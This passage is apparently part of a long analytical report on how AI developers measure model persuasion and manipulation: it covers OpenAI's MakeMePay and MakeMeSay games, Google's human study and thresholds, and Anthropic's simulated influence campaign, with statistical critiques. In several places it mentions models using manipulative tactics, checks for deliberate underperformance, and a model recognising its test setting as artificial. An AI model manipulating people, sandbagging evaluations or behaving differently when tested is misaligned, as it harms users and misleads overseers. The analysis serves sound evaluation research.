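Those two statements are hard to reconcile if the games measure manipulation. GPT-4.5 obtained payments in 57% of games, against 36% for deep research, and won 72% of codeword games, against 62% for o3-mini. If these scores are good evidence of an ability to manipulate people, they suggest an increase that OpenAI should have explained. Otherwise, they give little support to a reassuring conclusion.

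OpenAI's safeguards are a partial answer, because they could keep risk steady while ability rises. For GPT-4.5, they include safety training for political persuasion tasks, monitoring, and investigations of suspected influence operations. The games don't test whether these safeguards have that effect, since GPT-4.5 did not refuse to play.

In both 2025 cards, OpenAI also wrote that it was reconsidering its approach because real-world persuasion depends on how content is personalised, how widely it is distributed and how people encounter it over time. The influence operations it had detected often used repeated exposure or emotional reliance, which MakeMePay and MakeMeSay do not include.

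OpenAI deserves credit for trying to find out what its models could do without safeguards. Its framework calls for tests of the worst known case, including versions trained for a particular kind of misuse, and the o1 card reports MakeMePay results with and without safety mitigations. For deep research, OpenAI left out the version without mitigations because the released model didn't refuse to play the games, and it described the released model's results as "the maximum capability elicitation" for that reason.

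This is slightly overstated. A model that agrees to play can still play more cautiously because of its safety training, and OpenAI acknowledges in the same section that mitigations may reduce manipulation in MakeMePay. OpenAI also calls its results a likely lower bound, which is a better description.

### What readers made of the games

Stephen Fowler acknowledged OpenAI's disclosure that MakeMePay tests how well one model manipulates another, but objected that its description of the game suggests manipulation of people in general. He asked whether any experiment had shown that the game predicts how well a model manipulates a human. He added that he had learned of the test only an hour earlier and that other benchmarks probably had the same problem.

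He does not accuse OpenAI of hiding anything. The deep research card describes MakeMePay as a game in which one model tries to persuade another to make a payment, and its summary table lists the target as GPT-4o in "a simulated game". OpenAI's GitHub page for the game also says the other party is simulated. OpenAI described GPT-4.5's result in MakeMeSay just as precisely, saying the model was "best at getting GPT-4o to perform the undisclosed task".

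OpenAI introduces MakeMePay as a measure of "models' manipulative capabilities". Its table lists the ability tested as "Manipulation" for MakeMePay and "Social Engineering" for MakeMeSay. Both games appear under a persuasion rating that OpenAI defines in terms of convincing people. OpenAI describes the games accurately, but a reader who looks only at the headings and the rating could easily conclude that the scores show how well a model manipulates people.

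TechCrunch reported that o1 was "20% more manipulative", but attributed the MakeMeSay figure to MakeMePay. In the same sentence, it left out that GPT-4o was the target and presented a difference in scores on one game as a difference in how manipulative the models were.

The 20% figure also became ambiguous. A 20% increase over the 30% win rate that OpenAI had published for GPT-4o in codeword games could mean 36% if the increase is relative, or 50% if it is in percentage points. Fanatical Futurist repeated the TechCrunch sentence, along with the suggestion that the o1 models might be "significantly more manipulative". Fowler also found a blog post that presented MakeMePay as a test of how well o1 could be used to persuade people.

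Although the journalists are to blame for attaching a result to the wrong game, OpenAI is responsible for the broad labels. If OpenAI had called the first ability "getting GPT-4o to pay in a role-play", a journalist would have found it harder to write that o1 was more manipulative without adding "towards GPT-4o".

OpenAI did correct its wording on another occasion. In February 2025, its document on deep research seemed to link its work on persuasion to its decision not to offer the model through its API, the service that lets other companies build a model into their own products. An update to TechCrunch's *Why OpenAI isn't bringing deep research to its API just yet* reports that OpenAI called this wording incorrect, said the two matters were separate, and changed the document. The episode shows that readers can easily mistake a remark about research for the reason behind a release decision,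 especially when a system card covers both.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

On 15 April 2025, about seven weeks after publishing GPT-4.5's record scores, OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks, leaving biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria for tracking a risk in advance. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not already present without the model), and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

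OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (its published rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse, including influence operations. The announcement doesn't identify which criterion persuasion failed to meet.

OpenAI's doubts about its own tests may partly explain why persuasion is on neither of the new framework's two lists of risks, but they can't be the whole explanation. The second list, called research categories, is for possible severe risks that don't yet meet the criteria for the first and need better threat models and tests. It includes sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, which is hard to measure almost by definition. OpenAI may have judged that persuasion's harms are too gradual or too easy to reverse. That reasoning is more convincing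 for political opinion than for fraud, where a victim can lose their savings in an afternoon.

The revision also removed the Low and Medium levels, leaving only High and Critical. A model rated Medium for persuasion, as GPT-4.5 was, would therefore have lost its label even if persuasion had stayed on the list. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI would no longer specifically evaluate its models' persuasive abilities, an area in which recent models had already reached Medium.

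*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collected reactions for Fortune. Oren Etzioni, founder of an organisation that offers tools against AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake at a time when language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics, argued that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion may be especially dangerous for children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the company's openness in general but worried about developers lowering a risk's priority just as their models approached it.

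Others were less critical. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory matter, and noted that AI's persuasive power in politics was still contested. An AI safety researcher outside the company, whom Goldman and Kahn do not name, thought it was reasonable for OpenAI to rely on its terms of service. He argued that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and less clearly defined than help with a chemical attack or a cyberattack.

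The unnamed researcher has a good point about testing. Monitoring can detect repeated contact with the same people, which OpenAI had identified as important and which a ten-minute game can't reproduce. A company shouldn't decide whether to release a model based only on a test that can't distinguish Medium from High.

But this doesn't justify ending the tests. Monitoring begins only after release, covers only what the company can see, and gives outsiders no score to compare between models. OpenAI could have dropped the rating and kept publishing results as a warning signal, labelled as one model's success against another. Bogen's concern is also hard to dismiss, because OpenAI removed the category after its models' scores rose sharply and published no explanation of what the rise meant. The timing doesn't prove that the scores caused the change, and OpenAI had already said in both February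 cards that it was rethinking its approach.

### Later cards and xAI's reuse of MakeMeSay

Persuasion has not returned to prominence in OpenAI's safety reporting. The *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September 2026, lists the seven most important points about the launch, and none concerns the model's ability to persuade or manipulate people. They cover cybersecurity, resistance to jailbreaks, alignment, monitoring and safer behaviour in various settings. The closest is a finding that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely when asked to help commit fraud, but this concerns its willingness to help a criminal, not its ability to deceive a victim. The overview only summarises highlights, so the full system card may still include a persuasion test.

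Meanwhile, xAI had adopted MakeMeSay but changed the target from GPT-4o to a version of its own Grok 3 Mini that doesn't reason before answering, so its scores aren't comparable with OpenAI's. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports a 12% win rate and accurately describes the task as covertly persuading another AI model.

Grok 4.1 won no games, and xAI concluded in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) that "broadly, we do not believe it poses risks due to advanced persuasion capabilities". Grok 4.20 then won 8% of games, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). By this time xAI had moved the game from its "Persuasion" category to "Harmful manipulation", which it linked to large-scale disinformation campaigns and damage to a society's ability to know what is true.

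xAI reasoned that MakeMeSay is "a particularly simple manipulation benchmark", so a model that does badly at it is unlikely to pose significant risks from advanced persuasion. The argument would work if every dangerous manipulator needed the skill that the game tests, and if low scores always meant that the skill was missing. OpenAI's results are evidence against the first condition. Deep research did worse than GPT-4o at MakeMeSay but collected more money in MakeMePay than GPT-4.5, the best codeword player.

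The second condition is doubtful too. Scores of 12%, 0% and 8% would mean that Grok had some ability to manipulate in August 2025, none in November and some again the following April. xAI removed its safeguards for the first two tests and reported pre-mitigation results for the third, so ordinary refusals are a less likely explanation. But a model can also lose by breaking the rules, and xAI reports neither the number of games nor how the model lost them, so a score of zero is very hard to interpret.

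xAI overreached more clearly than OpenAI did with its Medium ratings. OpenAI used several tests for most of its models, warned that the results were a lower bound and acknowledged that real-world persuasion involves more than the tests measure. xAI drew a conclusion about risks from advanced persuasion from a single word game played against one of its own smaller models. It usefully notes that the game is simple, but it treats this as a reason for more confidence in a low score. The simplicity doesn't justify that confidence, because the game tests the wrong skill.

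xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published in August, does not list MakeMeSay in its contents. The card has sections on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, mental health and sycophancy, but none on persuasion or manipulation.

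## Google's and Anthropic's manipulation thresholds

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, Google added harmful manipulation to its safety framework and published a capability threshold for it. Two months later, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached that threshold. In 2026, Anthropic began testing its models in a simulated influence campaign and set a threshold that it calls Tier 2. Google based its finding on an experiment with people rather than a simulation, but both companies need a rule for deciding which results are high enough to matter.

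### Google's definition

Google's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, mark the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), a model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" as people interact with it. It must also be reasonable to expect "additional expected harm at severe scale" as a result, where "additional" means compared with a world without generative AI.

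This definition is demanding. A model that persuades many people to sign a petition may not meet it because the stakes are low, and one that slightly shifts how people invest their pensions may not meet it because the change is small. But Google gives no number for "substantially" or "severe scale" and doesn't list the high-stakes contexts, so two careful readers could disagree about whether the same results meet the definition.

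Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold concerns outcomes. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) starts from El-Sayed and colleagues' distinction between process harms and outcome harms, but focuses on outcomes because the framework is about what models can do. More frequent use of manipulative tactics would therefore not by itself bring a model closer to the threshold.

If Google finds that a model has not reached the level, it treats the model's risk in that domain as acceptable, reasoning that the model should lack the abilities needed to cause severe harm. If the model has reached the level, Google must judge that its safeguards reduce the risk enough before releasing it, and must support that judgement with a safety case, a structured argument that reviewers can assess.

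Google also sets an alert threshold below each level. If a model stays under that threshold, Google assumes that the models it develops before the next round of testing will not reach the level.

### What changed in version 3.1

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, keeps the wording of the manipulation threshold and still labels it exploratory. It raises the recommended security for a model that reaches the threshold from level 2 to "2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google doesn't recommend stronger security because it expects harm from manipulation to develop more slowly than some other harms and thinks society can defend itself against large-scale misuse.

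The new version also introduces Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. Google set them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and for a model's ability to evade oversight, but not for manipulation. A model that could help run a damaging but limited fraud may therefore fall below every threshold Google has set for manipulation.

A less visible change is in how Google may respond when a model reaches an alert threshold. Under version 3.0, Google could add further assessments if the model was still far from the critical level. Version 3.1 says the response may include updating the alert threshold itself. This can be sensible, since an alert that goes off far too early is of little use. But Google hasn't published its alert threshold for manipulation, so outsiders couldn't judge whether moving it after a high score was justified.

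### The study behind the Gemini 3 Pro finding

According to King, Google's safety tests of Gemini 3 Pro are based on the methods in its large 2026 study. For the November 2025 report, Google recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. In the adversarial condition, 421 people talked to a chatbot that Google had instructed to persuade them of a position and given a set of manipulative techniques it could use. In the control condition, 189 people read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. As in the larger study's policy experiments, Google measured how much people's beliefs changed and how willing they were to donate or sign a petition.

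Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro both influenced people significantly more than the flashcards did on most measures. Google found no statistically significant difference between the two models and reported that the results did not come near its alert thresholds. It concluded that Gemini 3 Pro has some ability to influence beliefs and behaviour but does not reach the critical level.

Google also counted manipulative tactics, both in these conversations and in simulated ones. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when it was instructed to persuade and in simulated conversations where it only had to help a user reach a decision, which is closer to ordinary use. Google DeepMind reported the increase and promised to keep monitoring it and to explore further safeguards. But because the threshold concerns misuse and outcomes, Google relied mainly on the belief and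 behaviour results to decide whether the model had reached it.

Google wrote that it "did not see evidence" that the extra tactics made the model more effective. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the study was to detect a real effect.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large. A study may find no significant difference because two models are equally persuasive, or because it had too few participants to detect a real gap. A study's power is the probability that it would find a significant difference if the true gap were a given size. With 80% power, about four out of five repetitions of the study would find a significant difference if the gap were that size.

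For two groups of n people, where a share p of each changes its answer, the smallest gap that a study can detect with 80% power is roughly:

gap = 2.8 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84, for 80% power.

Google doesn't make clear how it divided participants between the models. If the 421 people in the adversarial condition were split evenly between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each model talked to about 210. With rates near 50%, the smallest detectable gap would be:

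2.8 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 210) ≈ 0.14, or 14 percentage points

The caption to Google's results gives 421 and 189 "for each model", which could instead mean that each model had its own 421 conversations. If so, the detectable gap would be about 10 points.

| People per model | Smallest gap detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 105 | 19 points |
| 210 | 14 points |
| 421 | 10 points |
| 1,570 | 5 points |

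The first row matters because each belief measure may cover only part of the sample. In the larger study, Akbulut and colleagues scored people who already leaned towards the model's side separately from those who leaned against it, and Google may have done the same here.

Suppose Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro were each tested on 210 people, and changed the minds of 50% and 54% of them respectively. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −6 to +14 points. Google could correctly report no significant difference, even though the new model might be somewhat less persuasive than the old one or much more persuasive. If the true gap were 5 points, a study of this size would fail to detect it more than 80% of the time.

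Google's summary table reports "no significant uplift versus prior models". A statistician would take this to mean that the study did not detect a statistically significant increase, but many other readers will take "significant" to mean "important" and conclude that the new model is no more manipulative than the old one, which the study did not establish.

To support that stronger claim, Google would have to decide in advance how large an increase would matter, then rule out an increase that large. If it chose 5 points, the upper end of the confidence interval would have to fall below 5. If the two models were equally persuasive, a study would need roughly 1,240 people per model to have an 80% chance of meeting that requirement, even with a fairly lenient one-sided test at the 5% level.

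Small increases can also add up over several releases. If three successive models were each 5 points more persuasive than the one before, the third would be 15 points ahead of where the series began. Yet with 210 people per model, each comparison with the previous model would probably find no significant difference. Google partly guards against this by also comparing every model with flashcards. That baseline doesn't change as models improve, provided that the cards, topics and participants stay much the same.

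### A threshold that readers cannot see

The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro does not by itself show whether Gemini 3 Pro reached the critical level, because two equally persuasive models could both be dangerous. Google's conclusion depends on its other finding, that the results were not near the alert thresholds. Readers can't check that finding because Google doesn't publish the thresholds.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) reports that the model's highest odds ratio for belief change was 3.6 compared with the non-AI baseline. This was the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and did not reach the alert threshold. If Google states the threshold as an odds ratio, it must be above 3.6.

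But an odds ratio depends on the flashcards as much as on the model. The larger study's odds ratio of 4.76 for finance is an example, because the finance flashcards were weak. Google published that study a month after the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card, and readers can't tell whether 4.76 would have crossed the alert threshold or whether Google would have discounted it because of the weak flashcards.

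The odds ratio of 3.6 is also fairly imprecise. If 30% of 189 card readers and 61% of 210 chatbot users had changed their minds, the odds ratio would be about 3.6, with a 95% interval from roughly 2.4 to 5.5. Because 3.6 is the highest of several results, chance has probably pushed it up somewhat. A shared maximum is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally persuasive.

Google could disclose more about its manipulation tests, as it does for cyberattacks in the Gemini 3 Pro report. The model solved 11 of 12 hard cyberattack challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, which put it above the alert threshold. Google then gave it 13 harder and more realistic challenges. It completed none of them from start to finish, and Google concluded that it had not reached the critical level. Because the report gives the evidence for each step, an outsider can disagree with that conclusion,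 for example by arguing that the harder challenges were too hard. For manipulation, the report has no second, harder test and doesn't explain what result would have triggered an alert.

Google has reasons not to publish a precise threshold. Research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage, as Google stresses, and a precise figure might suggest more certainty than anyone has. Version 3.1 also allows alert thresholds to draw on expert judgement as well as scores, so there may be no single number to publish. But Google could describe the kind of result that would have changed its conclusion. Without that description, the published evidence supports only the claim that Gemini 3 Pro influenced people more than flashcards did in one UK study, and that Google considered the effect too small to trigger an alert.

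The broader conclusion may well be correct, since signing a petition is very different from causing severe harm. But that difference also makes the study weak evidence about high-stakes decisions, whatever its results. Google has a category for cases where it "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a level. It initially could not rule this out for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domain, but concluded after further analysis that the model had not reached the level. For manipulation, Google gave a plain "No" when assessing whether Gemini 3 Pro had reached the level, even though it called both the threshold and its own assessment exploratory.

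Google's additional checks address other questions. Outside testers sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy and found a low rate of overtly harmful responses, which is evidence of what the model will write but not of whether its writing changes minds. Google also ran automated checks for deliberate underperformance in every domain and found none. It manually reviewed transcripts for this only in its tests of AI research ability and misalignment, where Gemini 3 Pro sometimes identified its surroundings as artificial.

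### From Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4

Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro for manipulation in Deep Think mode, which gives the model more computing power to reason before it answers. This makes sense for a safety assessment, since someone misusing the model could use the same mode. Google reported the result in a single table entry, which includes the odds ratio but not the number of participants or a confidence interval. It referred readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for more detail.

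Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes the executive summary of Google's 217-page safety report on the model. In the summary, Google says it cannot rule out that Gemini 4 Argon, without safeguards, is approaching thresholds for cyberattacks, biological information, and the ability to understand its situation and evade oversight. Manipulation remains one of the framework's risk domains but is not among these three. This suggests that Google was less worried about it, but the list includes no result that readers could compare with the 3.6 for earlier models.

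Google's wording in the Gemini 4 summary is more cautious than "not reached" and fits the evidence better. A developer who "cannot rule out" a danger admits that its tests have not settled the question, and under Google's framework this leads to safeguards. Google could have said similarly of manipulation in 2025 that its study found no sign that Gemini 3 Pro was near the threshold but could not measure influence over high-stakes decisions.

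Mowshowitz found many of the scores in the Gemini 4 report hard to interpret. He also accuses Google of switching the comparison between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro so that Gemini 4 always came out ahead, most clearly on sycophancy. If he is right, this is a further problem for any finding that relies on a comparison with an earlier model, because Gemini 4 might be no more manipulative than one older model but clearly more manipulative than another.

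### Anthropic's simulated influence campaign

Anthropic introduced its test with Claude Mythos Preview. The test simulates an influence campaign, so it covers a different part of the problem from Google's conversations. A campaign takes planning, a supply of material and coordination, as well as persuading individual readers. A model could be good at organising a campaign but bad at writing convincing messages, or the reverse.

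The simulation has no human audience, so a high score is evidence that a model can carry out the steps of a campaign, but not that real people would believe the result.

In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged a helpful-only version of the model to be well below the capability needed. Using that version was a good choice because it makes refusals an unlikely explanation for the low score. Google, by contrast, describes using only instructions to bring out Gemini's abilities.

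Two months later, the result was different. Section 5.1.3 of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a score in the Tier 2 range but calls it "inconclusive". The two are the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 to the public and restricts Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, to vetted users.

Because the two versions differ mainly in those areas, limiting access to Mythos 5.1 does little to keep any ability to run influence campaigns from the public. To prevent such campaigns, Anthropic would have to rely on Fable 5.1's refusals and on monitoring for misuse and closing accounts. The meaning of the score therefore matters for both the widely available model and the restricted one.

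The higher score could reflect a specific gain in skill at influencing people, or simply a more capable model. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all of its cybersecurity tests, and better planning and persistence would also help in a simulated campaign. The cause may not matter much for safety, since a campaign run by a generally capable model could do just as much harm. It matters more for predicting how later models will score, because if the score mostly follows general capability, they will probably reach the same range.

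### Accepting low scores and discounting high ones

The two cards look inconsistent, because Anthropic drew a conclusion about the model's capability from a low score but declined to draw one from a high score. A critic could argue that results on this test can support releasing the model but can never count against it.

There is a good case for treating low and high scores differently, because doing well in the simulation may be necessary but not sufficient for running a real campaign. A model that can't keep a simulated campaign on track will probably fail with a real one, which is harder. But a model that succeeds in the simulation might still fail in reality, because real people ignore its messages, platforms remove its accounts or opponents respond.

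An invented example shows how strong this defence is. Suppose that before the test, Anthropic thinks there is a 20% chance a model could run an effective campaign. The table shows how that estimate should change after a low or high score, depending on how often capable and incapable models score high.

| Capable models that score high | Incapable models that score high | Chance of real ability after a low score | After a high score |
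|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 2% | 32% |
| 70% | 50% | 13% | 26% |
| 95% | 10% | 1% | 70% |

The first row matches the defence. Nearly every capable model does well in the simulation, but so do half of the incapable ones. A low score is then very reassuring, because it cuts the estimate from 20% to 2%. A high score raises the estimate only to 32%, so it would be fair to call that result inconclusive.

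Yet even in the first row, the high score raises the estimate by more than half. This is not an accident of the numbers chosen. Before the test, the possible estimates afterwards, weighted by how likely each is, have to average out to the starting estimate. In this case, there is a 41% chance of a low score and a 59% chance of a high one:

(0.41 × 2.4%) + (0.59 × 32.2%) ≈ 20%

If a low score would lower the estimate of a model's ability, a high score has to raise it. A developer can therefore give a low score more weight than a high one, but can't consistently treat a low score as reassuring and a high score as uninformative. "Inconclusive" is a reasonable description of what Anthropic knows about Mythos 5.1's real ability, but not if it means that the company should be no more concerned than before the test.

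The second row shows what happens if a model can be capable without doing well in the simulation. If 30% of capable models score low, a low score reduces the estimated probability that a model is capable only from 20% to 13%. To support its conclusion about Opus 5, Anthropic would therefore also have to give reasons to think that a model that is dangerous in reality would do well in the simulation.

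That might not be true for at least two reasons. First, people can make up for what a model lacks. If the simulation requires a model to manage a whole campaign, a model that plans badly will score low, but experienced propagandists could do the planning themselves and use the model only to write thousands of convincing messages. Google allows for this in its work on cyberattacks by asking how much a model would reduce an attacker's costs, instead of asking only whether it could carry out the attack alone. Second, the test may not bring out everything the model can do. Using a helpful-only version deals with refusals, but better tools or instructions might still raise the score.

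In the third row, incapable models rarely score well, so a high score is strong evidence of danger. The case for calling the Tier 2 score inconclusive depends on how often a model that couldn't run a real campaign would still score in that range. That frequency can't be estimated from simulated scores alone, without evidence of how they relate to effects on people.

### After a high score

If a score in the Tier 2 range doesn't show that a model has Tier 2 ability, the range works more like an alert threshold than a capability threshold. That is an acceptable use of simulated tests, and their defenders recommend it. But an alert is useful only if it leads to action, such as an experiment with people, stronger safeguards or closer monitoring for misuse after release.

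Google followed this pattern with cyberattacks. When Gemini 3 Pro crossed the alert threshold, Google used the harder challenges to look for abilities that the first set might have missed, rather than concluding that the model was dangerous. The model failed the harder challenges, but Google still kept safeguards in place.

Elsewhere in the same card, Anthropic takes precautions when it is uncertain. It judged "with some uncertainty" that Fable 5.1 fell short of CB-2, its second biological threshold, and released the model with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. In cybersecurity, it chose a wider safety margin while it works on its classifiers, the programs that detect and block risky exchanges, and accepted that they would block some harmless requests. Applying the same approach to influence campaigns would mean treating the model as though it might have Tier 2 ability until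 better evidence showed otherwise.

When a developer introduces a test, it can say that a high score will only be a reason to investigate further, and readers can then hold it to that. If it waits to say so until a model has scored high, readers will reasonably wonder whether it would have questioned a low score as closely. Google can move an alert threshold after a model has crossed it, which raises the same concern.

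Anthropic kept a section on malicious influence campaigns in its November 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* criticizes more broadly how the company decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. In his account, Anthropic gathers a lot of data, sees the numbers rise with each model, and then makes a judgement based more on impressions than on a rule. He thinks the decisions are usually good, but he asks Anthropic to state what higher number on the biological tests would have triggered the next threshold.

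That request applies to both companies' manipulation tests. Google has results from human participants but has not published a figure at which it would act. Anthropic has a named tier, and when a model scored within that tier's range, the company called the result inconclusive.

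## The evidence that a broad claim would need

Suppose a developer tells its new model to play a con artist in 1,000 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, which holds $100. GPT-4o pays in 600 of them, giving the model a 60% win rate. All figures for this model are invented. The developer must then decide what to write in the system card. Stanford HAI recommends asking what a company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. A validity argument in Kane's style needs five inferences to get from this score to a release decision. If one fails, the developer can still publish the narrower claim that the earlier ones support.

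### What the game alone can support

A payment rate is only as accurate as the program that counts the payments. In Dementaviciute and colleagues' version of MakeMePay, the model that reads untagged donations could mistake "I would never give you $20" for one. To check the count, people who don't know the program's verdict would read a random sample of conversations. Suppose they read 200 recorded payments and reject 10, then read 200 of the other games and find 4 payments that the program missed. The corrected count is:

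(600 × 0.95) + (400 × 0.02) = 578 payments, or about 58%

If they had rejected 80 of the 200, the rate would drop to about 37%, and the developer would have to fix the scorer before publishing anything. Once the count holds up, the broadest claim the system card could make is that the model, when told to play a con artist, got GPT-4o to pay in about 58% of 1,000 games.

A developer that tests one instruction on one target can leave both out of its claim only if it shows that the result recurs with other prompts, targets and scorers. Suppose four target models pay in 60%, 35%, 20% and 5% of games. The average is 30%, but the 95% interval for the average across similar targets runs from roughly zero to 67%, which is too wide to support the broader claim. If the four had paid in 54%, 57%, 60% and 63% of games, the interval would be about 52% to 65%.

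A scripted persuader is another useful check. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had five leading models and a script argue with simulated targets. The script only repeated that the statement under discussion was true, or that it was false. It came second among the six persuaders against an ordinary language-model target, first against a target whose instructions also described related beliefs, and last against a target that used a probability model to update its beliefs. In one conversation about internet censorship, the script shifted the ordinary target by 89 points out of 100, while GPT-5 shifted it by less than one.

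The imagined developer should therefore also test a script that sends only the message "Please give me your money." If the script wins 55% of games, the model's 60% mostly reflects a generous target. Switching to the third kind of target would not settle the matter, because the evidence that it responds like a real person is weak. An AI judge rated it about as humanlike as real participants (81 against 80 out of 100), but Moore and colleagues found it barely better than the ordinary targets at reproducing how particular people's beliefs changed.

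If the results are similar across all the variations tested and the script does badly, the system card could say: "Across the prompts, targets and scorers we tried, the model gets language models in the role of people to pay in most games."

### From simulated targets to people

The next inference, from the game to people, needs human participants and a forecast. Suppose results for earlier models imply that a model with this score should get about 25% of people to hand over part of a £10 bonus, compared with 10% who do so after a polite request. The developer records the forecast, then recruits 2,000 UK adults and assigns half to each condition. If 24% pay the model and 10% pay after the polite request, the difference is 14 points, with a 95% interval from about 11 to 17, which is consistent with the forecast. If only 11% pay the model, the difference is 1 point, with an interval from about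 −2 to 4, and the inference to people fails even if the model did well in the game.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends choosing one main outcome before the experiment, giving every group the same interface, and requiring a p-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new causal claims. It also offers sample wording for reporting the size of an effect with its uncertainty interval and naming the people and setting the result applies to.

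A broad claim needs to name the people tested because they can change the result a great deal. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes an AI-literacy exercise in which people act as a language model in training. Those who did it had 42% lower odds of being persuaded by AI agents than a control group. The same reduction in odds in the imagined experiment would cut the share who pay from 24% to about 15%, so a developer could make its model look much safer by recruiting people familiar with AI.

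An average can also hide large differences between people. Moore and colleagues tracked people's beliefs during conversations with GPT-5. Of the 84 people, 44 hardly changed their beliefs, while the other 40 shifted substantially early on and then partly reverted.

Even a large effect on payments doesn't establish manipulation, since some participants may have felt generous. To test this, the developer could randomly assign a third group to a version of the model that may ask for money but may not lie or apply pressure. If 24% of that group also pay, the manipulative tactics added nothing, and the developer should write "persuaded" in the card. If 12% pay, the developer could write, "In a UK experiment, the model manipulated some participants into giving up a small sum."

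### From an experiment to a release decision

In the experiment, the developer instructed the model to manipulate people and paid them to talk to it. To claim that similar effects would occur outside the experiment, the developer needs evidence that criminals could get past the model's safeguards, that their targets would reply, and that people would still give in when they had more to lose than a £10 bonus. Attempts to break the release version's safeguards can provide the first kind of evidence. For the other two, the developer would have to look at reports of fraud and at how people have misused its earlier models.

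A broad claim would also need a comparison with what criminals can already do. If a freely downloadable model gets 23% of similar participants to pay, releasing one that gets 24% adds little. That result would defeat the claim that the release makes fraud worse, but it wouldn't show that the model is any less able to manipulate people.

Some of this evidence can't exist before a model is released. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the EU's AI Office has discussed using data on real-world use alongside pre-release tests. The developer of a new model could start with a small group of users, or use evidence from earlier models and explain why the new one should behave similarly. If the evidence is good, the developer could write in the system card, "Someone who got past our safeguards could probably use this model to take money from more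 people than existing tools allow."

The last inference, to a decision, depends on values as well as facts. If a developer thinks that wrongly releasing the model would do 50 times as much damage as wrongly delaying it, it should delay once the probability of severe harm exceeds about 2% (1 ÷ 51). If it thinks the damage would be four times as great, the cut-off is 20% (1 ÷ 5). Two companies could therefore agree on every experimental result and reach opposite decisions, and readers can't tell why unless the companies publish how they weighed the two errors.

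A decision about a particular safeguard also needs evidence that the safeguard works. For example, the developer might plan to limit how many strangers a user can contact through the model. If tests show that fraudsters easily get round the limit while charities lose a useful service, the argument for the limit fails. Otherwise, the developer could write in the system card: "We are releasing the model with a limit on bulk messaging because we expect the limit to prevent more harm than it causes."

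### Claiming that a model is not dangerous

Suppose the model had won 5% of its games, and the developer wanted to write that it cannot manipulate people to a dangerous degree. One well-run experiment can show that a model can manipulate someone, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't, because a better prompt, a different audience or a longer conversation might have worked.

The developer first has to try hard to make the model succeed, which researchers call elicitation. The release version might score 5% because it refuses most games. A helpful-only version might win 40%, and successive rounds of better instructions and further training might raise this to 52%, 59% and 60%. The final figure is the best estimate of what a determined criminal could achieve, and the levelling off gives some reason to think that more work would add little. If the score was still rising when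 the developer stopped, the final figure is only a lower bound.

Next, the developer needs a margin, which *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines as the largest difference that does not matter in practice. Researchers must choose it before they see the data, as regulators of medical trials require. A non-inferiority test then checks that a new treatment is not worse than an existing one by the margin or more. For a manipulation test, "worse" means more manipulative, and the developer has to show that the upper end of the 95% interval for the difference lies below the margin.

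The table shows how this works with a margin of 5 percentage points. In each row, an older model that the developer considers acceptable gets 20% of participants to pay.

| Participants per model | Paid the new model | 95% interval for the difference | Significant increase? | Increase of 5 points ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 21% | −7 to 9 points | No | No |
| 2,000 | 21% | −1.5 to 3.5 points | No | Yes |
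| 2,000 | 24% | 1.4 to 6.6 points | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 22% | 0.9 to 3.1 points | Yes | Yes |

The first row has the same problem as Google's comparison of Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The increase in the last row is real but smaller than what the developer had decided would matter.

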